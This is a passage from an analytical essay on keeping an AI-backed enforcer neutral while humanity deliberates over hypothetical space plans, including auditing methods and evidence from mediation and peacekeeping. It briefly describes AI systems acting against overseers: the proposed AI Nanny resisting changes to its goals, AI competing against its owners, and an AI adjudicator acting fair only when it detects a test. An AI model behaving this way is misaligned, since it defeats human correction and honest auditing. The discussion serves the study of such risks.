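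Paired requests measure what Patten calls neutrality of treatment, but an adviser with a perfect score could still steer people in several ways. With a score of 98.3%, the other 1.7% of pairs could all favour the same side. Two answers of equal quality may also differ in how many people they persuade. If engineers have written far more about starships than about staying at home, an adviser might offer 30 checkable claims for Expand and 15 for Stay, all well written. Hackenburg and colleagues' findings suggest that the longer list would persuade more people. A test for the deliberation should therefore count claims as well as grade quality. It would also need to compare all three plans, because a model could treat Expand and Stay equally but give Divide only a sentence at the end.

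A company can also keep its model fair while taking sides by other means. Urfi (2026), in *Választási információkat nyújt az amerikaiaknak a Claude*, points out that while Claude is supposed to inform voters impartially, Anthropic spends considerable sums on candidates it likes. An enforcer that provided an even-handed adviser but spent heavily on campaigns would likewise be taking sides.

### How governments define acceptable answers

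President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models bought by US federal agencies to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (quoted in Schaul). Developers must not deliberately build ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Companies can comply partly by disclosing the model's instructions and test results.

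The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it is meant to keep out, which makes its definition of neutrality part of a dispute between American political parties. It applies only to government purchases, but companies may adjust the model they sell to everyone in order to comply. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets Anthropic's work on even-handedness as an attempt to bring Claude into line with current US political demands. Anthropic began working on the problem before the order, so political pressure can't be the whole explanation.

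China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" rather than stay neutral, and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system. A 2024 technical standard turned such rules into tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set includes questions about China's political system, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

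Either approach would burden the three plans unequally if an enforcer applied it to AI advisers. Under rules like China's, an adviser could compare the engineering of Expand and Stay fairly freely, but it would have trouble discussing Divide, because group C wants to discuss who should govern each region and whether people may reject their present rulers. Under the American order, an official would have to judge whether a proposal to reserve places on the first ships for every nation was a neutral safeguard or forbidden dogma, because the text doesn't settle such cases.

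### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that AI cannot be fully politically neutral. No point on the political spectrum is neutral, they say, because moderate views are also views, and saying nothing favours whoever is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify a developer's intentions or predict an answer's effects. Models also learn from biased material, and because their answers vary at random, even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes favour one side.

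These arguments count more against neutrality of effects than against equal treatment, both for an adviser and for the enforcer. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality comes in degrees and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table shows how these apply when a delegate asks whether humanity should settle space.

| Technique | What the adviser would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | The delegate gets no help |
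| Avoidance | Give related facts without a recommendation | The choice of facts can hint at one |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present every reasonable view | Somebody has to define "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | Answer, and label the answer's slant | The slant can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Give every delegate the same answer | Delegates can't adapt it to their own values |
| Reflective neutrality | Match the delegate's own outlook | It reinforces what people already think |
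| System transparency | Publish a description of the model's general slant | The slant remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Leave delegates to consult models with different slants | Comparing them takes effort |

An adviser that refuses to answer would suit the deliberation poorly, because groups without their own experts would lose more than groups with them. An adviser that matches each delegate's outlook would make A, B and C more confident in the plans they started with, which defeats the purpose of reflecting. Presenting all reasonable views is more promising, provided that each group writes and approves the summary of its own plan. The adviser's owner would then have less power to decide what counts as reasonable.

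Diverse advisers have the same advantage as rival studies. Group B has a reason to use its adviser to find the danger that the enforcer's adviser left out, and a delegate who hears both will usually learn more than one who hears a single balanced account. This approach also doesn't require anyone to build a neutral machine. But the advisers have to be similarly capable, and a ban on building stronger AI would preserve whatever gap existed when the restraint began. If the enforcer's models were far ahead then, the other groups would have to rely on weaker advisers or the enforcer's for the whole deliberation. The enforcer could close the gap by giving each group a copy of its best adviser to retrain as it liked, but it would then have to trust the groups not to use those copies to break the restraint.

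## Keeping enforcement apart from the deliberation

A power that could not vote, control the agenda or supply AI advisers would have fewer ways to favour Expand, Stay or Divide. Several writers have proposed separating the force that protects humanity's choice from the process of making it. Their designs differ mainly in how much they let the enforcer decide.

### Christiano's decoupling

Paul Christiano's ideas about early agreements are part of a wider proposal to decouple deliberation from competition. He counts thinking about what we want, learning from each other and resolving disagreements as deliberation, and making money, fighting wars and running advertisements as competition. He worries that competition rewards whichever people and ideologies are best at winning, and that AI will accelerate competition until it derails deliberation.

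Christiano suggests that two rivals, Alice and Bob, let AI systems compete for them while they think. Alice's system would earn money, defend her and shield her from the rivalry, and Bob's would do the same for him. Both could take their time to work out what they want, and then tell their systems how to use what the systems have gained. The long reflection would instead require Alice and Bob to pause their competition. Christiano calls this a tall order, because they would have to stop fighting and also stop any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage.

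This works only if the AI systems do what their owners want. Otherwise the most successful systems might be ones that compete for their own ends, and Alice's system could end up competing with her. The systems also need to be about equally capable. If groups A, B and C start with equal wealth, and A's AI earns 5% a year while the others earn 4%, A will own 57% of their combined wealth after a century. Groups B and C would have deliberated in peace, but each would have less than A to spend on carrying out its conclusions.

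Somebody would still have to stop the AI systems from starting a war. Christiano expects strong global coordination before anyone settles space, so his proposal shrinks the enforcer's job without removing it.

Christiano thinks persuasion is the hardest part to separate. People need to hear each other's arguments, but they can also filter what they tell each other or play on each other's fears. If two people suspect each other of this, both have a reason to make themselves smarter as fast as possible, which is the race they wanted to avoid. They could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, but might not trust each other when they met again. They could agree on rules against manipulation, but these would hurt people with money for advertising and people whose views do well in shouting matches. Christiano expects the result to be messy and doubts that full separation is possible.

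He also admits that decoupling would benefit some people at others' expense. He notes that some people may simply want something from Earth to spread through the universe, and that they gain when competition shapes values. Members of group A who want this could fairly complain that decoupling removes an advantage Expand would otherwise have.

Christiano shares the worry that people would think less well without competition, because under decoupling a community that reasons badly would keep its share of the galaxy. In the discussion of the proposal, Wei Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value, while Christiano guessed about 20%. Neither had much evidence. An enforcer that shared Dai's view would be tempted to supervise how each group thinks, which would make it part of the deliberation again.

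### An AI that only keeps the peace

In a 2026 essay, Matolcsi proposes that AI systems act as the enforcer. They would keep the peace between the major powers and prevent anyone from building smarter AI or other terrible weapons. He argues that these two tasks need much less wisdom than building a superintelligence.

The peacekeepers could be about as intelligent as people, with a great many working in parallel. Matolcsi says he knows people he would trust to uphold such basic rules even if someone made a billion copies of them. He thinks AI systems as thoughtful and benevolent as the average researcher at an AI company could also uphold them, given some checks and balances.

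On the path to superintelligence, by contrast, each generation of AI has to design a successor that keeps its values, while its concepts change in ways no human can follow. If each generation has a 98% chance of passing its values on intact, they have a 67% chance of surviving 20 generations. Peacekeepers that build no successors don't face this risk. Matolcsi also expects a superintelligence to become so persuasive that the idea of impartial advice would no longer make sense.

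One commenter found it hard to imagine AI systems that are wise enough to police the world without drifting from their purpose but not wise enough to manage the move to superintelligence. Matolcsi replied that there is a wide gap between the two jobs. He is probably right. By analogy, an honest police officer needn't be fit to choose a country's constitution.

But for the arrangement to be stable, Matolcsi says, the peacekeepers would need enough force that no government could switch off their surveillance on its own territory. In a footnote, he would also have the new order guarantee everyone's right to leave their country, and perhaps remove a few small dictators if the whole UN Security Council agreed. These may be good ideas, but they already take the first draft of the mandate beyond keeping the peace, and an enforcer that removes dictators is judging political institutions.

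Matolcsi also expects the AI systems that win a war or secure a treaty to become influential advisers. He fears they would repeat their creators' enthusiasm for building stronger AI. To keep force apart from persuasion, humanity would have to bar the peacekeeping systems from advising anyone on the deliberation.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a more ambitious enforcer in 2012. His "AI Nanny" would delay superintelligence until people understood it better. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, and would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large number of robots. Goertzel listed the goals and constraints its builders should give it:

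- It should strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.
- It should hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It should help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- It should prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do these things.
- It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
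- It should stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misinterpreted its goals.

The planned replacement limits how long the Nanny rules, but it also settles a question that was meant for the deliberation. People who never want a superintelligence to take charge would lose after 200 years, whatever they had argued. The mandate to abolish involuntary death would also change who votes, as would any permission for life extension.

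The majority clause protects large groups better than small ones. A ruling that damaged only Expand might anger all of group A, but A is only a third of humanity, so the clause wouldn't stop the ruling. Any group could still tell the Nanny that it had misread its own goals, but the Nanny would decide which critics were thoughtful.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends Plan A, a deal under which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal slows AI research, makes the methods of frontier training centres public, and lets companies in several countries reach similar levels. Each side would also control switches that could destroy the other's new computing power if the deal collapsed. Plan A therefore begins with two powers deterring each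 other, rather than with a single enforcer.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the scenario's example of how an unclear case would be settled. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators think it is dangerous. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping accepts a ban that binds both countries. In general, a practice is banned everywhere when "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider it unsafe.

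The essay objects that this still relies on force, even if the force is well informed. Countries usually sign agreements to replace contests of strength with a procedure, and Plan A has no procedure between protesting and destroying each other's data centres. One of the scenario's creators replied below the essay that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and would gladly adopt something better than realpolitik if anyone proposed it.

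*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, from the same team, adds that the plan has no central planner and that regulators would ban only the most dangerous research. Anyone could check the regulators' work, because the evidence would be public. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that outside evaluators can supply knowledge, but not legal authority or a way to settle disputes. Public evidence would make a biased ban easier to criticise. But as long as bargaining power decides what the ban covers, Plan A doesn't separate the strongest countries' preferences from the rules they enforce.

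Monitoring under Plan A could also let the governments that enforce the deal read most of what delegates ask their AI advisers. According to the essay, the plan would let chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s (a common AI processor) serve consumers worldwide under a guarantee that nobody keeps their conversations. The limit for computing without that guarantee is the equivalent of 100 billion H100s, so fully private use would be about a millionth of the total. A deliberation would need a much larger private share, and the scenario's creator said the plan would still work with one.

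Plan A also includes a heavy tax on AI persuasion, one of the few concrete attempts to deal with the problem Christiano left open. The team says it doesn't love this solution and would like somebody to work out how to apply it. A tax collector would need to distinguish persuasion from advice, and whoever drew that line would affect which arguments people heard.

By the end of the scenario, AI systems make most decisions and people own shares of space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* quotes a supplement suggesting that each colonising probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colony from seizing resources that belong to others. This mandate is extremely narrow, but it depends on an answer to who owns what. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the distribution of wealth before AGI would carry over into permanent ownership of galaxies.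 Even a guard that treats the colonists evenly presupposes that Stay has lost, because it is on a colonising probe.

The scenario's rules for space also forbid slavery and torture, and according to its supplement, defining these might take serious reflection by an advanced AI. One of the scenario's creators wrote in a discussion of it that AI systems might by then be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, but that making them that good could be very difficult. An enforcer that has to work out what counts as suffering is doing part of the deliberation itself.

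### Yudkowsky's requirement

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky required the designers of the first superintelligence to avoid hijacking humanity's destiny. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over who designs it. Every group would have a reason to build an AI first if it carried out its makers' values, but groups would have much less to fight over if it would do the same thing whoever built it.

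Yudkowsky proposed that the AI predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and that it act only where those wishes agree. He considered letting one person, a "Last Judge", see the predicted result and veto it. If the project stops after a veto, the judge has little chance to choose the outcome. But suppose the designers could adjust the method and try again, and each attempt had a one in three chance of producing Expand. A judge who vetoed everything else would get Expand within three attempts about 70% of the time.

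Before the AI predicts anything, the designers also have to decide whose wishes count, how to extrapolate them and how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need more agreement to act than to hold back. This caution is sensible, but it favours Stay in the same way as an 80% threshold for launching ships.

### Writing and interpreting the mandate

Every one of these designs leaves somebody with decisions that could favour one plan.

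| Design | Who writes the mandate | Who interprets unclear cases | How the founders' preferences could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's decoupling | Each owner for their own AI, and all of them for the common rules | The AI systems, guided by their owners | Better AI for some groups, and rules on persuasion |
| Matolcsi's peacekeepers | The winning country or coalition | The peacekeepers, subject to checks and balances | Added duties, and the conditions for ending the restraint |
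| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Its builders | The Nanny, after hearing objections | Goals it resists changing, and the AI that succeeds it |
| Plan A | Mainly the American and Chinese governments | National regulators, then political leaders | Bargaining power, and the rules for owning space |
| Yudkowsky's proposal | The programmers | The AI, from its predictions of people's wishes | The choice of whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them |

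Even a little freedom to interpret its mandate lets an enforcer influence the choice between Expand, Divide and Stay. Suppose the mandate forbids preparing a launch or permanently dividing the solar system. One company wants to test a full-size interstellar engine, and several communities want to lease separate regions of Mars for a century. The enforcer could reasonably allow or forbid either. Allowing only the engine test would help Expand, allowing only the leases would help Divide, and forbidding both would help Stay.

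Founders also have to decide whether anyone may change the mandate later. If they can amend it themselves, they can bring their preferences back in. If nobody can, as Goertzel's design comes close to requiring, any bias in the original mandate lasts as long as the enforcer does.

### Narrow mandates in UN peacekeeping

UN missions offer some evidence on how narrow mandates work in practice. The Security Council writes the mandate, tells the mission to carry it out impartially, and usually expects the parties to reach their own political settlement.

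In Cyprus, the wording of the Council's resolution helped one side. In March 1964 the Council created a force to prevent fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Turkish Cypriots had stopped taking part in the government a few months earlier, but the resolution addressed "the Government of Cyprus" and required that government's consent for the force. So before the force existed, the Council had treated a government run by Greek Cypriots as the government of the whole island.

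The force has helped keep Cyprus mostly calm since 1974, yet decades of talks have failed to reunite the island. J. Michael Greig and Paul Diehl, in *The Peacekeeping–Peacemaking Dilemma* (2005), found that mediation and settlements were less likely where peacekeepers were present. This may be partly because peacekeepers go to conflicts that are harder to settle. But a calm ceasefire also takes away a reason to compromise. A restraint that worked equally well might do the same, which would suit group B.

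The mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo took sides more openly. In 2009 it gave the Congolese army transport, fuel and rations for an offensive against a rebel group. Human Rights Watch documented more than 1,400 killings of civilians in the area that year, about half of them by the army and its allies. In 2013 the Security Council added a combat brigade to "neutralize" armed groups, and the brigade helped the army defeat the M23 rebels. The mission was still supposed to be impartial, but its mandate now included helping the government extend its authority.

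Emily Paddon Rhoads, who studied this mission for *Taking Sides in Peacekeeping*, traces the change partly to the UN's broader idea of impartiality, which asks peacekeepers to judge the parties' conduct and protect civilians by force. The mission also depended on the government. A host government can delay visas, close airfields or expel a mission, as Mali's did in 2023, while rebels have no comparable legal power. In *Enabling Autocracy?* (2019), Sarah von Billerbeck and Oisín Tansey argued that the UN helped Congo's rulers become more authoritarian by strengthening their administration and signalling that they could get away with it.

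In Côte d'Ivoire, one UN mission had both force and a say in the outcome. Its head had to certify the 2010 presidential election, and he confirmed that Alassane Ouattara had beaten the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo, who refused to leave. The following year the Security Council authorised the mission to stop the use of heavy weapons against civilians. This applied to both sides, but Gbagbo's forces held most of the heavy weapons in Abidjan, the main city. UN and French helicopters attacked those weapons, and Ouattara's fighters captured Gbagbo soon afterwards. The UN said it was not a party to the conflict. Ouattara probably did win the election and the weapons were killing civilians, so the mission may have acted rightly at each step, but it still decided who governed.

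The preferences of the body that writes the mandate can also affect how many troops it sends. Michelle Benson and Jacob Kathman, in *United Nations Bias and Force Commitments in Civil Conflicts* (2014), found that the Security Council tended to commit more troops when a side it favoured was doing badly in the fighting.

AI peacekeepers would escape some of these pressures. They wouldn't need visas, and they could apply the same text in the same way for a century. But they would need electricity, data centres and repairs. If the founding power supplied these, the peacekeepers would depend on it much as the Congo mission depended on Congo's government. A ban on interstellar engines would also resemble the rule on heavy weapons, because it would mostly affect whichever group had built the engines.

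### How much separation can achieve

Even partial separation would be worthwhile. An enforcer can't trade votes or set the agenda if it has no delegates, and it can't reward friendly governments with aid it doesn't control. If the founding power's citizens took part in the deliberation through a body with no authority over the peacekeepers, they could argue for Expand as forcefully as anyone without frightening the other groups as much.

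These designs don't prevent people from imitating the founding power out of admiration. Separation also can't produce a mandate that affects all three plans equally. But the groups can reduce the founding power's control over what the mandate favours by writing it together, preferably before one of them has a decisive lead.

It is harder to keep the enforcer from deciding unclear cases. If the peacekeepers referred each one to a panel with one member from each group, and two members could decide, A and C could combine against B. If the panel had to be unanimous, any group could block a decision, and the default would determine whether the engine test went ahead. Judges drawn by lot from all of humanity would avoid fixed alliances, but they would probably rely on AI advisers for technical questions, and those advisers might be biased.

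The groups could also share control of the machines. If every change to the peacekeepers' instructions needed approval from A, B and C, the founding power couldn't quietly rewrite them. But any one group could then block an urgent repair, and group B might do so if the fault happened to keep everyone at home.

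## How outsiders could test a claim of neutrality

An enforcer would rule on engine tests, leases and repairs for decades, and groups that lost would often suspect bias. If groups B and C thought the enforcer secretly sided with A, the obvious check would be to count how often A wins.

### Why counting wins proves little

Suppose A would win half its disputes before a fair enforcer. An auditor wants only a 5% chance of accusing a fair enforcer, and an 80% chance of catching one that lets A win 60% of the time. The number of independent rulings the auditor needs is

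n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The square roots measure how much a single ruling varies by chance, under a fair enforcer and under a biased one. The 1.96 limits the chance of falsely accusing a fair enforcer to 5%, and the 0.84 raises the chance of detecting a biased one to 80%. The auditor would suspect favouritism if A won at least 111 of the 194 cases.

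| How often A really wins | Rulings needed | Time at ten rulings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 5 years |
| 60% | 194 | 19 years |
| 55% | 783 | 78 years |

Real rulings are rarely independent. If the same official decides cases in batches of ten, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, the auditor needs 543 rulings instead of 194.

The auditor also has to know that the fair rate is 50%. At the World Trade Organization, complainants win about 90% of the cases that reach a ruling, probably because governments seldom bring weak ones. Anyone who expected an even split would wrongly conclude that the judges were biased against defendants.

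Bias can also fail to show up in each side's win rate. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people settle disputes whose result they can predict and go to court over the close ones. If B knows that the enforcer leans towards A, it will drop many cases that a fair judge would find close and pursue only those strong enough to overcome the lean. B may then win half the cases it pursues, which would make the enforcer look neutral.

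The final decision provides even less data, because it happens only once. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the enforcer is steering humanity towards Expand, and that steering would raise Expand's chances from one in three to 60%. If Expand wins, the outsider should raise the probability of steering only to 64%. That is not enough evidence to conclude that the enforcer steered the decision, and the ships may already have left by then.

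Outsiders therefore have to examine how the enforcer makes the many smaller rulings that come before the final one. Such tests mostly measure equal treatment, and reveal much less about the enforcer's aims or its effects on each plan's chances.

### Fixed criteria and hidden names

The enforcer could publish its criteria before any applications arrive. For example, it might allow an engine test if the vehicle carries too little fuel to leave the solar system. Independent reviewers could then apply the criteria to the same applications. If they agree with each other on 95% of applications but with the enforcer on only 80%, the enforcer is probably following some other rule, and the reviewers can learn whom that rule helps from the disputed cases.

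This test catches an enforcer that changes its standards to suit the applicant. An enforcer could still pass by writing slanted criteria at the start, such as strict limits on engines and none on long leases. It could also use terms as vague as "undue risk", which nobody could show it had misapplied. The reviewers would then disagree with each other, which would at least show the groups that the criteria decide few cases.

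A clerk could also remove the applicant's name from each file before officials rule on it. Auditors could then compare these blind rulings with ordinary ones to see how much the names had mattered.

Commercial arbitration shows one limit of this method. Each side in a dispute often names one of the arbitrators, and Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* argues that these arbitrators probably favour the side that named them. A party can choose someone already inclined to its view, and that person may then feel some loyalty to it. Hiding who made the appointment would remove the loyalty, but each party could still choose someone who leaned its way.

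Blinding also fails when the details in a file identify the applicant. If only group A builds interstellar engines, an official who wants to hurt A can recognize its engine applications even with the names removed.

### The same case with the parties swapped

A more direct test is to submit the same case twice with the parties reversed. In one version A asks to test an engine and B objects, and in the other B asks and A objects. A fair adjudicator should give the applicant the same answer both times.

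In a 2004 paper, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used a similar method to study employers. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up CVs, putting names common among white Americans on some and names common among black Americans on others. The CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls from employers.

A human judge who has already decided a case will remember it, so auditors have to give the two versions to different judges, who may disagree for reasons unrelated to the names. If A wins 60% of the time as the applicant but B wins only 40%, auditors would need about 97 rulings on each version, or 194 in total, to detect the difference reliably. That is the same total as before, but they no longer have to guess the fair rate.

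Auditors can give an AI adjudicator both versions of a case, resetting it to the same state before each so that it doesn't remember the other. Suppose it decides four-fifths of cases on their merits and gives A the rest. If the merits favour each side equally often, A wins 60% of the time, as before. But A wins both versions of every case in that last fifth, while B never wins both. Six such pairs, all favouring A, would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, and testing 39 pairs would give auditors roughly an 80% chance of finding at least six.

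Auditors would need more runs to test an adjudicator whose answers vary at random, but they could put 10,000 pairs through it in the time a court takes to hear one case. That many pairs would expose a bias far too small to find in a century of real rulings. Companies that test models for political even-handedness already use paired requests in much the same way.

Any group that keeps a copy of the adjudicator can also replay real cases. The same model with the same file and settings should reach the same ruling, apart from small differences caused by the hardware. If the official ruling differs from the replay, somebody may have changed the model, the file or the answer.

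A biased power could still pass these tests. It might let auditors test one model and then use another, though replays would help expose this. It might train the model to behave fairly whenever a case looks like a test, so auditors would need to hide their cases among real ones. It could also skew the evidence before the adjudicator sees it. For example, if inspectors visit B's sites twice as often as A's, even a fair adjudicator will convict B more often.

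Swapping names also can't detect a preference for one type of project over another. An engine test and a century-long lease on Mars are different cases, so nobody can swap A for C without changing the facts. Auditors could ask reviewers from all three groups to choose pairs of projects they consider equally risky, but A and C might never agree on a pair.

### Records and rulings against oneself

Uneven inspections would show up in the enforcer's records. Outsiders could check which complaints it never investigated, how long it took to decide each application, and whom its officials met before ruling. If an enforcer approved 90% of applications from both A and C but took 30 days to decide A's and 300 to decide C's, C would fall behind despite the equal approval rates.

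Outsiders should choose the files themselves. If officials did an improper favour in 2% of cases and left some trace of it, 150 files chosen at random would contain at least one such case about 95% of the time. If the enforcer chose the 150 files, they might contain none. Officials could still arrange favours in unrecorded conversations, or classify the awkward files as secret. Some secrecy would be legitimate, because inspection records might teach readers how to build forbidden AI. Each group could appoint a few people to read the secret files and report only whether the enforcer had followed its criteria.

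People also tend to trust a power that rules against itself. Such a ruling is good evidence of fairness only if a biased power would have been unlikely to make it. Suppose a fair enforcer would rule against its own largest company in half of all close cases, and a biased one in only 5% of them. One adverse ruling then multiplies the odds that the enforcer is fair by ten. If the case is so minor that a biased enforcer would also rule against the company half the time, the ruling is not evidence of fairness.

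A patient enforcer could exploit this by losing a hundred minor cases and cheating in one that mattered. Auditors should therefore agree in advance how much each case matters to the enforcer, and examine the most important ones separately. Even then, a power that wanted the groups' trust until the final vote could benefit from losing an important case.

### Why a neutral mediator may not be believed

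Part of the enforcer's job would be to warn groups about each other, but *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) gives a reason why groups might not believe such warnings from a neutral mediator.

In his model, one side is content with the present division of something, and the other may be willing to fight for more. The mediator learns something about the other side's willingness to fight and advises the contented side, which then makes an offer. The mediator gives up nothing by advising, so the contented side has to ask whether the mediator would have a reason to lie.

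Suppose group B holds 60 of 100 units and group A might fight for more. In a fight, B would have a 40% chance of winning everything, and it would lose 30 units by fighting, whether or not it won. A's loss from fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 units, so there is an even chance that A would rather fight than accept the current division. The mediator's information about whether A would rather fight is right 60% of the time. These numbers are from Kydd's illustrations, multiplied by 100.

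Now suppose the mediator privately concludes that A probably won't fight. If B trusts the mediator, Kydd's formulas give the following results.

| What the mediator tells B | What B offers to keep | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|
| "A probably won't fight" (honest) | 50 | 20% |
| "A probably will fight" (a lie) | about 42 | about 3% |

A mediator that only wants to avoid fighting will lie to B, because B makes a more generous offer when it is frightened. B can work this out, so it ignores the mediator's warnings even when they are true.

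To be honest in both situations, the mediator has to care how much B keeps. If the mediator would also lose 30 units in a fight, then by the formulas it must value each unit B keeps between 0.78 and 1.38 times as much as B does. A mediator that values those units less will exaggerate the danger to get a settlement, while one that values them more cares so much about what B keeps that it will hide a real danger from B.

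Kydd's examples are the Falklands in 1982 and Kosovo in 1999. Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the islands. The warning was true, but Galtieri didn't believe it, and Haig admitted his sympathies were with Britain. In Kosovo, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told Serbia's leader that NATO was preparing a ground invasion. Russia was friendly to Serbia, and Serbia accepted the terms. Kydd notes a rival account in which Russia had by then stopped siding with Serbia and the invasion threat mattered little.

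The model covers only one of a mediator's tasks, and its mediator can offer nothing except its word. An enforcer that showed B satellite pictures of A's launch sites would need less trust. But if the enforcer couldn't share its evidence, B might reasonably disbelieve it even if it was completely neutral, so the groups' trust in its warnings would be a poor measure of its neutrality.

### Evidence on biased mediators

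Later researchers disagree about whether bias helps. Burcu Savun distinguished a mediator's absolute bias, its ties to one side, from its relative bias, how its ties to the two sides compare. According to *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024), she argued in 2008 that relative bias matters more. A mediator with close ties to both sides could therefore be less biased in practice than one with a weak tie to only one side.

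Isak Svensson studied civil wars from 1989 to 2003 and found that mediators with ties to the government were particularly good at producing agreements. Mediators with ties to the rebels had no such effect, as Menninga reports. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson 2013) attributes this to the government's fear that rebels will misuse the recognition and power a settlement gives them. Rebels can ease that fear by accepting a mediator from the government's side. Svensson also found that agreements reached with biased mediators more often included power-sharing, outside security guarantees and the return of displaced civilians. Mediators close to the government tended to secure amnesties for it, which may help end a war but lets abusers go free.

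Other studies favour impartial mediators. Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006) combined a model with statistical evidence and concluded that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Beber's *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (2012) argues that biased mediation is relatively ineffective, though its support for this is qualitative. It also suggests that the mediators most likely to succeed are unlikely to take part. If so, comparing the mediators who did take part leaves out many who would have done better.

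These studies examine whether the parties signed an agreement, what it contained or whether the fighting stopped, but none examines whether the mediator's preferences changed the terms. A mediator could have an excellent record of ending wars and still favour its friends in every settlement. In Kydd's model, a biased mediator sometimes leaves its own side worse off, because it succeeds by persuading that side to concede. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi, who studied crises from 1918 to 1988 and found that countries challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was their ally. But many of those mediators were great powers and may have used threats and rewards instead of advice.

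The findings on teams of mediators are more useful for the deliberation. Menninga examined mediation in civil wars between 1989 and 2005, almost half of which involved several mediators. Agreement was more likely when each side had a friendly mediator on the team, but this held only for small teams, and the effect on whether the violence stopped was less straightforward. *Leanings and Dealings* reports a similar pattern among international organisations from 1975 to 2004. Organisations whose member states supported both sides did better than those whose members had no stake.

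An enforcer could copy this by sending its warnings through three officers, one from each group, who had all seen the same evidence. B could then believe its own officer about A's rockets without first deciding whether the enforcer was neutral. This might also reduce the number of complaints which no outsider could settle. Norway tried to mediate even-handedly in Sri Lanka, but Svensson writes that its support for the weaker side's peace organisation made it look partial to the rebels. Treating both sides identically would have left the weaker one at a disadvantage, so Norway risked seeming biased either way.

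### Nicaragua's case against the United States

Outsiders can also test a claim of neutrality against the power's past behaviour. The United States has lost rulings in public and given up controls it could have kept, so its record shows how one dominant power behaved when neutrality became inconvenient.

In the early 1980s the United States supported rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA helped to mine Nicaraguan harbours. The United States had accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in 1946, and had promised to give six months' notice before ending that acceptance. On 6 April 1984 it announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua filed its case three days later, and the Court ruled that the notice period still applied.

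The United States took part in Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) while it could still win on jurisdiction. According to the ICJ's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, it lost that argument in November 1984 and withdrew in January 1985. Later that year it ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction through the State Department's *Letter and Statement concerning Termination of Acceptance of I.C.J. Compulsory Jurisdiction* (1985). In June 1986 the Court rejected its claim of collective self-defence, found that it had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and interfered in that country's affairs, and ordered it to pay reparations.

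The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's favor, and it never paid compensation. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after its voters had elected a government that Washington preferred to the one that brought the case.

The notice rule exposed an attempt to change the terms just before a dispute, as a rule fixed in advance should, but it didn't stop the United States from leaving. An enforcer's promise to accept outside judges might likewise last only until they ruled against it on something it considered vital.

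One case from the Cold War can't show that a dominant power always behaves like this. In October 1984, before the same court had ruled on jurisdiction in Nicaragua's case, one of its chambers divided the fishing grounds of the Gulf of Maine between the United States and Canada. Both countries accepted the line. Money was at stake, but not a government's survival, and the two countries had agreed on the judges.

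### The WTO's missing appeal judges

The WTO offers a longer record. Its members can appeal a dispute ruling to an Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom hear each case. All members must agree to each appointment. The United States blocked one judge's reappointment in 2016 and then all new appointments, and by 11 December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes that the Biden administration did not reverse the block on new appointments that began under Trump.

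At a meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the judges' vacant seats, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States complains that the judges created obligations no member had agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) adds that limits on the judges protect the country from rules its Congress never approved.

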